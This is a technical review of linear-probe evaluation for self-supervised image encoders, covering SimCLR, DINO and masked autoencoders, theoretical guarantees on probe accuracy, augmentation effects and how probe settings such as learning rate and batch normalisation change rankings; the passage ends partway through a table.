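# Linear-Probe Evaluation of Self-Supervised Representations: When It Misleads About Generality, and the Alternatives

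## What a linear probe measures and what its score is taken to show

An encoder is a trained network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into one or more vectors of numbers. These vectors are the input's representation, and their entries are the features. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data by having it solve a task built from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture. The features are meant for other tasks, called downstream tasks, such as naming the animal in a photograph or sorting galaxies by shape, for which labels exist but may be scarce. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as learning "generic representations useful across many tasks", whereas supervised training serves one known task.

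The linear probe is the usual way to measure whether an encoder meets that ambition. The evaluator holds the encoder fixed, trains a single linear layer on its features to solve a labelled task, and reports the accuracy. The task is most often ImageNet classification, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories.

### How an encoder learns without labels

Contrastive methods work by matching. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Such random changes are augmentations, which training treats as leaving an image's content the same. For each of the 2N copies the network has to pick out the partner from among the 2N − 1 others.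 If z_i and z_j are the output vectors for two copies of one image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. The loss falls as partners move together and other pairs move apart.

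The z in this formula is the output of the projector, a small extra network that takes the encoder's output h as its input. SimCLR discards the projector after training, and later tasks use h. Chen and colleagues found that classifying ImageNet images from h was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than from z. They conjecture that the loss pushes z towards invariance, meaning that z stays the same when an augmentation changes the image, so the projector can discard information about colour or orientation even when a later task needs it. To check this, they trained small networks to tell which of four rotations had been applied to an image. The networks were right 67.6% of the time when given h and 25.6% when given z, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

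Self-distillation trains without the wrong candidates. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which gives different crops of an image to two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Because nothing pushes the outputs for different images apart, both networks could end up giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening the result. DINO also has a projection head that is not used for downstream tasks.

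Masked reconstruction needs no pairs. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hid a random 75% of them. They ran the encoder on the visible patches and had a small decoder predict the missing pixels. After training, they kept the encoder and discarded the decoder.

These losses are not comparable with one another, so they cannot rank encoders from different methods. Even within one method, success at the training task is a poor guide to how useful the features are, so encoders need a separate test. When Chen and colleagues left out the normalisation of z, the network matched partners correctly about 92% of the time and its features reached 57% accuracy on ImageNet. A normalised version matched partners less often, 87.8% of the time, but its features reached 64.4%.

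### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder f, so that its weights stay as pretraining left them.
2. Run every labelled training image x through it and keep the vector h = f(x). For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, h is the 2,048 numbers that come out of the last averaging layer. A vision transformer outputs one vector per image patch plus a summary vector, the class token, and evaluators commonly take the class token.
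3. Fit softmax regression to the vectors and their labels. For D classes the probe computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

   where W has one row of weights per class and b one number per class. Softmax turns the D resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) over the training images.

4. Predict the most probable class for each image in a separate test set, and report the share that are right.

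*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) sets out nearly the same steps and adds a precaution, repeating the procedure with five random seeds and reporting the mean.

The fit is an easy optimisation problem. As Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, cross-entropy is convex in W and b, so there are no bad local minima to get stuck in. And since the features never change, an evaluator can compute them once and save them. Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images a second through ResNet-50 but read about 6,000 a second from disk. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses the same two-stage arrangement for current encoders such as DINOv3. (It works only if the evaluator forgoes fresh random crops while fitting the probe, which many protocols include.)

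### Separability is not information

Two classes are linearly separable in a representation if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. More than two classes are linearly separable if some W and b give the correct class the highest score on every input. Probe accuracy combines how close the classes are to being linearly separable with how well a boundary fitted to the training images works on new ones, which depends on how many labels the probe had.

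Neither part measures how much information the features contain about the label. A layer computed from the layer before it cannot contain more information than that layer did. Yet when Alain and Bengio attached probes along a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the last block. The later layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) reports the same gap for speech. A linear probe on its features identified which of 41 phones (speech sounds) was being spoken 64.6% of the time. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same features, close to the 74.6% of a network trained end to end on the labels, so much of the linear probe's apparent shortfall came from the form of the features.

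For example, the four inputs with x1 and x2 each equal to +1 or −1 can be represented as A = (x1, x2) or as C = (x1x2, x1).

| Input (x1, x2) | A | C | Label x2 | Label x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | + | + |
| (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | − | − |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | + | − |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) | − | + |

Converting A to C takes one multiplication. Converting C back to A also takes one, because multiplying C's two coordinates gives x1 · x1 · x2, which is x2. The two representations therefore hold the same information.

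Now let the label be x2. In A it is simply the second coordinate, and a linear probe can reach 100%. In C the positive points sit at opposite corners of a square, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), with the negative points at the other two corners. Suppose a linear score w1c1 + w2c2 + b were positive at both positive points. Adding the two inequalities cancels the weights and leaves 2b > 0. Being negative at the other two points would require 2b < 0. No line can do both, so at least one point of the four ends up on the wrong side, and 75% is the ceiling. (Softmax regression fitted to these four points does not get even that far. Its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which amounts to tossing a coin.)

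With x1x2 as the label, the result reverses, and a linear probe can reach 100% on C but at most 75% on A. With x1 as the label, the two representations tie. A readout that could multiply two coordinates would score 100% on all three labels from either representation.

### Nearest neighbours and fine-tuning

The k-NN probe requires no training. It stores the features of the labelled images, finds the k stored vectors nearest to a new image's vector, and predicts a label by a vote among theirs. Caron and colleagues reported it beside the linear score because they found that linear probing and fine-tuning both varied a good deal with settings such as the learning rate, while 20 neighbours worked well in almost every case. The k-NN probe doesn't need a flat boundary, so given plenty of labelled examples clustered at each of the four points above, it would score 100% from A or C on any of the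 labels. It relies on close neighbours sharing a label, which makes it sensitive to the scale of each feature.

Linear and k-NN probes can rank the same models differently. In the ResNet-50 results that Caron and colleagues collected, BYOL beats Barlow Twins under a linear probe (74.4% to 73.2%) but loses to it under k-NN (64.8% to 66.0%). Such reversals seem to be uncommon once the features are normalised to a common scale. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 pretrained models on ImageNet with normalised features and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two probes (1 would mean an identical order).

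Fine-tuning trains the encoder's own weights along with the new linear layer. It tests the encoder as a starting point, because training changes the original features before accuracy is measured. The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. But the same network trained from scratch on the same labels reached 82.5%, so pretraining added 2.4 points. Other readouts fall between linear probing and fine-tuning, such as the attentive probe, which learns to weight an encoder's many output vectors before a linear layer.

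### From diagnostic to standard score

The procedure is slightly older than the name. In March 2016, Zhang, Isola and Efros, in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to add colour to grey photographs, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to its layers using ImageNet labels. They called this a test of task generalisation, because the network had been trained on the same kind of images and only the task was new. To test generalisation to new data, they ran separate classification, object detection and segmentation experiments on the PASCAL dataset.

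The word "probe" came that October from Alain and Bengio, who used the same tool to find faults inside one network rather than to rank encoders from different laboratories. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a connection that skipped the first half, they used probes to show that the first half contributed nothing useful. Language researchers took up this diagnostic use, training classifiers on a model's internal representations to find out which properties those representations encode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this work.

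Between 2018 and 2020, ranking methods became the main use of linear-probe scores. van den Oord and colleagues presented their image results as a 9-point gain in linear ImageNet accuracy. A year later, Hénaff, Razavi and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, called linear classification "a standard benchmark", but still named transfer to a new task and dataset as the test of generality. Chen and colleagues led their abstract with a linear classifier's 76.5% accuracy, level with a supervised ResNet-50, and in their methods section described test accuracy as "a proxy for representation quality", though they also tested on 12 other datasets. In September 2026, *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) still reported k-NN and linear accuracy on ImageNet as standard practice.

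Linear probes are attractive partly because they take little compute. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2023), a study of radio-astronomy images, notes that this makes it practical to run a linear evaluation repeatedly while the encoder is still training. Probes also add little to the encoder. An ImageNet probe on ResNet-50 features has about 2 million weights, compared with the encoder's 23 million, and with no hidden layer it can only compute weighted sums of the features. A good score therefore seems to be due to the encoder, and *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) accordingly calls the linear probe "a strict measure of representation quality".

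An encoder can improve a probe's score without having learned anything, however. Alain and Bengio cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2% using the layers of an untrained network with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth target from enough random nonlinear features. A high score may therefore mean that the encoder is organised around the property in question, or only that it outputs many varied features.

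### Two claims behind one number

A linear-probe score depends on the readout, the number of labels, the task and the settings, as well as the encoder. The common protocol uses one linear layer, all of ImageNet's training labels and its 1,000 object categories, but leaves the optimiser, learning rate and feature scaling to the evaluator. The settings also include which encoder outputs form the representation. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) joins the class tokens of the last four layers for its smaller transformer, and joins a single class token to the average of the patch vectors for its larger one.

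With all of that held fixed, the score directly supports the narrow claim that one encoder is better than another for this task with this readout. Some studies need no broader claim. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) froze an encoder pretrained on 305,583 galaxy images and used 5,000 hand-labelled images to train and test a classifier for five galaxy types. The goal was a catalogue of those five types, so the test accuracy, up to 91.0%, measured the relevant performance.

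The wider claim is that the score shows generality, meaning how well one representation serves all the tasks it may be used for, including untested ones. Marks and colleagues describe the standard protocols as "proxy metrics" for such unobserved tasks. A proxy works only if the order of encoders on the tested task tends to hold on the others, which the probe itself cannot establish. *Probing the State of the Art* (Resnick, Zhan and Bruna, 2019) reported models that did poorly on linear classification but well at locating activities in video. In the four-point case the proxy fails completely. An evaluator who tests only on x2 will rank A above C, while one who tests only on x1x2 will reverse that order, and more test data would only make each more confident in their own ranking.

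## When a linear probe is the right test

The reversal in the four-point example does not harm a user who only ever needs x2. Similarly, a linear probe is the right test of a real encoder when the user will keep the encoder frozen, put one linear layer on top, and train that layer on tasks, images and label counts like those in the test. The test then closely matches the intended use, so the user needs no theory to justify relying on the score. This reasoning does not apply to a user who plans to fine-tune the encoder or train a larger readout.

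A claim about untested tasks needs a supporting argument. Since 2019, theorists have offered several arguments that if the data and the training pairs have certain properties, and training succeeds, a linear probe must do well on some family of tasks. These arguments differ mainly in how large that family is and how believable the assumed properties are.

### Training pairs from a hidden class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, suppose that the data come from hidden ("latent") classes, such as dogs and trees. The two members of a matching pair are independent draws from one class, and the non-matching example comes from a class drawn afresh. A downstream task asks a linear probe to tell some of these same classes apart. For two-class tasks, and one non-matching example per pair, they prove that

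$$L_{\text{probe}} \le \frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(L_{\text{train}}-\tau\right) + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\mathrm{Gen}_M$$

Here L_probe is the trained encoder's probe loss averaged over pairs of classes, and L_train is the lowest contrastive loss that any encoder of the permitted type can reach. Gen_M is the error from training on only M examples, which vanishes as M grows, and τ is the chance that two draws give the same class. The bound subtracts τ because the "non-matching" example actually matches when both draws give the same class, and no encoder can average a loss below 1 on such cases.

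The proof starts from the fact that contrastive training in effect classifies an input by comparing it with one random member of each class. Because the loss is convex, replacing that member with the average of its class cannot increase the loss, and scoring inputs against class averages is a linear probe.

The guarantee covers average performance across tasks built from the hidden classes, so performance on a particular task can still be poor. Arora and colleagues also give a counterexample in which training selects an encoder far worse than the best one available. A bigger problem is the assumption that the two images in a pair are independent given their class. In practice both are altered copies of one photograph, so they also show the same dog and background.

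### A bound in full

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) replaced independence with an assumption about overlap between augmented images. They used an augmentation graph, which has one vertex for every possible augmented image, in the training set or not. The weight of the edge between x and x′ is the probability that augmenting a random photograph twice gives x and x′. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have essentially no edge between them. Images of two very different French bulldogs may have none either, but they can be connected through a chain of intermediate bulldog images, each of which shares an augmented copy with the next.

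Two quantities matter, α and ρ_i. Given only an augmented copy, one can guess the original image's label with an error rate of at most α. The conductance of a group of vertices is the share of its edge weight that leads out of the group. Among all ways to split the whole graph into i groups, ρ_i is the lowest achievable value of the highest group conductance. If the images form m tightly connected clusters with little edge weight between them, each cluster can be its own group and ρ_m is close to zero. Splitting the graph into m + 1 groups means cutting through at least one cluster, so ρ_{m+1} is much larger.

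Suppose now that the encoder outputs k features, at least twice the number of classes in the task, and that training reaches the lowest possible value of

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where x⁺ is another copy of the same photograph as x, and x⁻ is a copy of a random one. (SimCLR's loss has the same two ingredients, with a different penalty for resembling other images.) Then the error of the best linear probe satisfies

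$$\text{error} \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^{2}}\right)$$

The numerator depends on the task and is small if augmentation rarely destroys the label. The denominator depends on the images and the augmentations and is large if each cluster is hard to split. The number of features, k, affects the bound through the subscript of ρ. Once k exceeds 2m, ρ is the conductance of a split that has to break a cluster. Õ omits constants and logarithms of k, so the ratio is not a predicted error rate, but it does show that halving ρ quadruples the bound.

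For two classes, and augmented images that are all equally likely, the argument is short. Write the labels of the N augmented images as a vector g of zeros and ones. The graph's Laplacian matrix L is built so that gᵀLg adds up the squared differences in g across edges. Two copies of one photograph rarely differ in label, so this sum is at most Nα. Minimising the loss gives features that span the k smoothest patterns on the graph, meaning those that change least across edges. Split g into the part that a linear combination of the features can reproduce and a remainder g⊥. The remainder contains only rougher patterns, and each of these adds at least λ_{k+1} to the sum per unit of squared length, where λ_{k+1} is the (k+1)th smallest eigenvalue of L. Therefore

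$$N\alpha \;\ge\; g^\top L\, g \;\ge\; \lambda_{k+1}\,\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$$

and the probe's mean squared error is at most α/λ_{k+1}. By a standard result in graph theory, the higher-order Cheeger inequality, λ_{k+1} is at least of the order of ρ², which gives the bound.

This assumes unlimited images and labels. The finite version adds one term that shrinks as the number of pretraining images grows and another that shrinks as the number of labels n grows. The label term includes r · C · √(k/n), where r is the number of classes and C is at least 2(k + 1). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labels, and ResNet-50's 2,048 features (k), this product exceeds 100,000 before any hidden constants. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem helps show which properties matter but does not account for any actual ImageNet score.

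Only α changes from task to task, so an encoder that meets the assumptions will work for a new task if augmentation seldom destroys the new label. The labels may merge clusters. If each dog breed is a cluster, for example, a task that labels them all "dog" qualifies. A task that splits a cluster across labels does not qualify, because many edges then join images with different labels.

Stronger augmentations have two opposing effects on the bound. They connect more images of the same class, which raises ρ, but they eventually make different classes look alike, which raises α. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) extends this work with upper and lower bounds, and concludes that augmentations must be strong enough to connect images within a class.

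### Every task the augmentations allow

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, start from the other end and ask what ideal features would look like. They sort inputs into kinds, where two inputs are of the same kind if the augmentations treat them as equivalent. An invariant task is any task that gives all inputs of a kind the same label. Their main theorem is that features serve every invariant task perfectly, and with as few labels as possible, exactly when

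- a linear classifier can tell the kinds apart,
- all inputs of one kind have identical features, and
- the features span at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of kinds.

The last condition explains the four-point example. Each of the four inputs is its own kind, so the features need three dimensions, but A and C each have only two. A linear classifier can identify every point from either representation, but each representation fails on one way of splitting the points into two classes, which accounts for two of the 16 possible labellings. The three-dimensional representation (x1, x2, x1x2) makes all 16 linearly separable.

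Real encoders probably fall well short of this. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features, a linear probe could solve every invariant task for at most 2,049 kinds. Cropping and colour changes rarely turn one ImageNet photograph into another, so the dataset's 1.28 million photographs presumably contain far more kinds than that. Some invariant tasks must then be out of a linear probe's reach, and a good score on one task doesn't show which ones. Dubois and colleagues also show that even a perfectly trained SimCLR need not produce ideal features for linear probes, because its loss compares two projected vectors while a probe uses the unprojected one. In theory, removing the projector from one side of the comparison fixes this. Making that change and adding feature dimensions raised their score on the smaller TinyImageNet benchmark by 5 points.

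For ideal features they also work out how many labels a probe needs. In the worst case its expected error after n labelled examples is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}$$

which is the chance that a given kind has not yet turned up among them. With 1,000 kinds, 1,000 labels leave an error of 37% and 5,000 labels leave 0.7%. Stronger augmentations mean fewer kinds and so fewer labels, at the cost of a smaller family of tasks.

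Wang (2024), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. The data lie on K smooth surfaces (manifolds), for example one each for blue shirts, blue dresses, red shirts and red dresses, and a task may label the surfaces in any of 2^K ways. With n unlabelled points on surfaces of dimension d, an algorithm needs a gap of order (log n / n)^{1/d} between the surfaces to learn features that separate them linearly. Augmentation replaces d in the exponent with a smaller number, d_s, the number of dimensions along which augmentation leaves an input unchanged. With a million points, d = 20 and d_s = 5, the required gap falls from about 0.57 to 0.11, ignoring constants.

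Wang then bounds the probe's error in terms of how closely the learned features approximate the ideal ones. Adding labels does little once the labelled set includes at least one example from each surface. The proof covers a method based on neighbourhood graphs and assumes that the number of surfaces and labels stays below a fixed limit, so it supports the general idea more than any claim about DINO or SimCLR.

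### Features for tasks nobody can name

In the results so far, the augmentations determine the family of tasks. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that when nothing is known about the task, features should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. LeJEPA's training loss has one term that pushes the encoder to give different views of an image similar vectors, and another, SIGReg, that pushes the overall distribution of vectors towards that shape.

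For linear probes, the argument compares two sets of features with the same information and total variance, one with the variance spread evenly over all directions and the other unevenly. If the probe has a penalty on large weights, there is always some task on which the uneven features give a more biased probe. For example, two uncorrelated features might have variances of 1 and 1, or of 1.9 and 0.1, with a penalty of 0.1 on the same scale. The penalty multiplies the correct weight on each feature by variance / (variance + penalty). With even features, both weights keep 91% of their size. With uneven features, the first keeps 95% and the second 50%, so the probe does much worse on a task that depends on the second feature and slightly better on one that depends on the first.

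Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, without a penalty, uneven features make the fitted weights vary more from one training sample to the next. This extra variation need not affect the predictions, because unpenalised least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the features.

Both results require only that the features have equal spread in every direction. The argument for a Gaussian shape comes from a separate theorem about k-NN and kernel readouts, which predict from nearby labelled points. Their bias grows with how steeply the feature density changes, and the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this steepness for a fixed total variance.

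This depends on what "unknown" means. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) states the assumption that labels are equally likely to change in any direction of feature space. That assumption fails for data that pair two modalities, and the paper derives a different best distribution for them. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) describes the optimality as minimax, meaning that no other distribution has a lower risk on its worst task. It also lists several 2026 proposals for other shapes, including a uniform distribution on a sphere.

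Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, support the same objection with experiments. They found that SIGReg enforces its Gaussian target only weakly. It accepted 90% of batches in which 64-dimensional vectors had been squeezed into 32 dimensions, and features trained with LeJEPA were measurably uneven. They then compared linear probes on vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. SIGReg reached 78.9%, and a regulariser that enforced the Gaussian more closely reached 80.0%. Dropping the Gaussian's requirement that a vector's length be independent of its direction raised the score to 81.0%. They explain that the encoder can then give ambiguous images shorter vectors.

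A good result on one favourable task can't refute a theorem about the worst task. But the experiment does show that features can have the best ImageNet score while being further from the distribution that protects against poor performance on unknown tasks.

### Labels that depend on what the augmentations change

Every guarantee that starts from augmentations fails when α is large. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested that case directly in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on about 125,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, and added random rotation to the augmentations in one version. They then trained linear probes to identify either the object or which of four rotations had been applied to the image. Xiao and colleagues also tested their own method, LooC, which trains several output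 spaces at once, each sensitive to one augmentation.

| Pretraining | Rotation, 4 classes (%) | Objects, 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation lowered MoCo's score by 17.8 points on the task that needed the angle, but by only 1.6 points on the object task. An evaluator who looked only at the object score would have missed the larger drop. The theory predicts this problem. Rotation was applied half the time, so even a perfect observer of the augmented copy could recover the original angle only about half the time. That puts α near 0.5, where the bound guarantees nothing.

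The damage extends beyond artificial tasks. On iNaturalist, a set of 1,010 species where colour often matters, a LooC encoder trained with colour and rotation changes scored 44.0%, against MoCo's 36.2%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the same encoder scored 79.2%, below MoCo's 81.0%.

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, split the standard augmentations in two. Using MoCo-v2 on ImageNet, they trained one encoder with crops and flips only, one with changes of colour and blur only, and one with the full set. The cosine similarity between an image's features before and after a change of hue was 0.42 for the crop-and-flip encoder and 0.99 for the colour-and-blur encoder. After a rotation, which none of the encoders had met in training, the order reversed, at 0.70 and 0.09. So an augmentation can also remove sensitivity to related changes that nobody listed. (The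 effect carried over, to a degree, to real changes of viewpoint and lighting.)

Recognition tasks did best with the full set of augmentations or with crops and flips. Pose tasks did best with colour and blur alone, and underperformed with the full set, which the field had adopted because it works for ImageNet. Combining the features of the specialised encoders consistently did well on both groups of tasks. The conflict therefore comes from asking one encoder to both keep and ignore the same property, and a linear probe on object categories favours encoders that ignore it.

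### Features that training drops anyway

Contrastive features can omit the information needed to predict a label, even when every augmentation preserves it. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to tell images apart, and a few easily learned properties may be enough for that. Twelve yes-or-no attributes can in principle distinguish 4,096 images. If an encoder finds twelve that survive augmentation, it can match every pair in a batch of that size without learning what the images show. This failure is called feature suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) argues that contrastive losses have many local minima where it occurs, even when the encoder has plenty of feature dimensions.

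A lower contrastive training loss is no evidence that an encoder's output contains the feature a user needs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls a feature suppressed if the distribution of the encoder's output vectors is the same for every value of the feature. It proves that, for any one feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes its values.

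Suppose each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 object classes and also has one of ten irrelevant marks that survive augmentation. The graph then has at least 10,000 clusters, and the guarantee from HaoChen and colleagues needs more than 20,000 features. With 2,048 features, training may use the available dimensions to encode the marks.

It is unclear how common this suppression is in ordinary photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) studied it using composite images that made features compete in a controlled way, and noted that many of these datasets are not fully realistic. Its experiments also mostly used losses that rely on non-matching examples, such as those of SimCLR and MoCo, although it predicted that other methods would behave similarly. It described suppression as an open challenge, and *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) still found few methods designed to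 address it. The later paper also noted that one remedy, adding a reconstruction loss, requires too much compute for large models.

### A checklist

The first two conditions are enough for a claim about the tested use. A claim about other tasks needs the rest as well.

1. The user will keep the encoder frozen and train a single linear layer on it.
2. The test's tasks, images and label counts resemble those of the intended use.
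3. The new task's labels survive the pretraining augmentations. To check, apply the augmentations to some labelled examples and see whether a person can still label them. If colour changes turn a red car yellow, a score on object categories is no evidence about a task that sorts cars by colour.
4. The new task merges categories that the probe can already separate. If it splits them, as when a probe tested on "bird" has to name species, it needs its own test.
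5. The encoder has at least as many independent features as there are kinds to regroup, minus one. With fewer, some groupings will fail even if the probe can name every kind.
6. The labelled set for the new task contains examples of every kind, including the rare ones inside a broad category.
7. The pretraining images have no easy identifying mark, such as a watermark or a scanner's border, that survives augmentation. If they do, probe for the needed property directly.
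8. Anyone who calls an encoder optimal for unknown tasks has said which tasks count, and whether the claim is about the average task or the worst one.

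## Settings and controls for a linear probe

Two careful teams can get different linear-probe scores for the same encoder, and the difference can reverse a ranking. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested two released vision transformers on ImageNet: a masked autoencoder (MAE) and data2vec 2.0, which learns by predicting a teacher network's features for hidden patches. The MAE scored higher with their own protocol (75.5% to 72.7%), but data2vec 2.0 scored higher with a protocol from an earlier paper (77.9% to 76.9%).

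A linear probe's results can depend on its settings even though fitting the probe is a convex problem. Evaluators usually stop after a fixed number of passes through the data (epochs), which can be well before the probe gets close to the minimum. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, moves the minimum. Reading a different layer gives the probe different features.

### Feature scale and the learning rate

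The learning rate, η, controls how far each training step moves the weights. For a feature x with weight w, a step of plain gradient descent changes w by −ηgx, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the probe's score. The feature's contribution to the score, wx, therefore changes by −ηgx². If another encoder outputs the same features on a scale ten times as large, each step changes that contribution by 100 times as much, so a learning rate that suits one encoder can be useless for the other. With Adam, the change is only about ten times as large, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient.

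Published learning rates for ImageNet probes run from 0.001 to 6.4, according to Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*. They took the official weights of six self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, and probed each with settings from several papers. Four of the encoders show the pattern (ImageNet accuracy, %):

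| Encoder | DINO's settings | MoCo v3's settings | DINO's, with batch norm | MoCo v3's, with batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.86 | 70.53 | 76.27 | 75.26 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.20 | 73.10 | 72.10 |
| MAE | 32.30 | 59.09 | 67.40 | 67.35 |
| Supervised | 79.43 | 78.85 | 79.33 | 78.83 |

With DINO's settings, DINO beats MoCo v3 by 29 points. With MoCo v3's settings, it loses by almost 3.

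The last two columns show results with batch normalisation added before the linear layer. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Any linear probe on the normalised features is equivalent to one on the original features with different weights, so normalisation makes a good solution easier to reach without making the probe more powerful. With it, the two groups of settings agree to within 1.5 points for every encoder, and both rank the six self-supervised encoders in the same order as a k-NN probe does. Lee and colleagues recommend batch normalisation as standard practice.

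Normalisation also stops weight decay from penalising low-variance features most heavily. It can lower the score slightly, as it did for DINO (from 76.86% to 76.27%), perhaps because it also enlarges features that are mostly noise.

The number of epochs seems to matter less for a linear probe than for a larger probe. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023), in *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, saw no overfitting when they trained linear probes on ImageNet, but the performance of a probe with hidden layers peaked after a few epochs and then fell.

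### Testing a gain with a rival's protocol

A new method may score better because the evaluation happens to suit it. Lowe and colleagues checked for this with their method, Bootleg. It builds on I-JEPA, which hides parts of an image and predicts their features, as computed by the final layer of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Bootleg predicts features from several of the copy's layers.

They rebuilt I-JEPA's linear-probe protocol, which trains 24 probes on each encoder and keeps the best. The 24 come from combining

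- the last layer or the last four layers joined together,
- batch normalisation or none,
- three learning rates, and
- two weight-decay values, one of them zero.

| Transformer size | I-JEPA (%) | Bootleg (%) | Gain, I-JEPA's protocol | Gain, Lowe and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.2 | 71.7 | +12.5 | +18.0 |
| Base | 69.5 | 76.9 | +7.4 | +9.7 |
| Large | 70.2 | 79.2 | +9.0 | +10.7 |

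The gain was smaller but persisted at every size. The rebuilt protocol gave scores within a point of the published ones for two MAE encoders and the largest I-JEPA encoder, so the rebuild seems sound.

The I-JEPA encoders are a weaker point in the comparison. No official weights were available at these three sizes, so Lowe and colleagues trained their own. The original I-JEPA paper reported 72.9% for the base size and 77.5% for the large one, well above these reproductions, and they could not explain the shortfall. Bootleg leads the published figures by 4.0 points at the base size and 1.7 points at the large one. For the large model, the size of the gain therefore depends much more on who trained the baseline than on which protocol was used to test it.

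Keeping the best of 24 probes also favours lucky ones if the same images are used to choose the probe and report its score. This can't matter much on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where the standard error of a 75% accuracy is only 0.2 points. With 200 test images, the standard error would be 3 points. Lowe and colleagues used a safer procedure for a set of 19 smaller tasks, in which they trained on 800 labelled images, chose the settings on another 200, retrained on all 1,000, and only then used the test set.

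### A pretraining setting that the probe misses

Weight decay also applies when the encoder itself is trained, and its effects there may not show up in the results of an ImageNet probe. Lee and colleagues pretrained iBOT, which combines DINO's loss with masked prediction, using different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the encoders on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, with three recipes: 1,000 epochs at a low learning rate, 100 epochs at a higher one, and 50 epochs with little regularisation.

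| Pretraining weight decay | ImageNet probe (%) | Cars, 1,000 epochs (%) | Cars, 100 epochs (%) | Cars, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0.04 to 0.4 | 74.25 | 91.98 | 55.66 | 21.77 |
| Constant at 0.04 | 74.23 | 87.80 | 89.52 | 81.09 |

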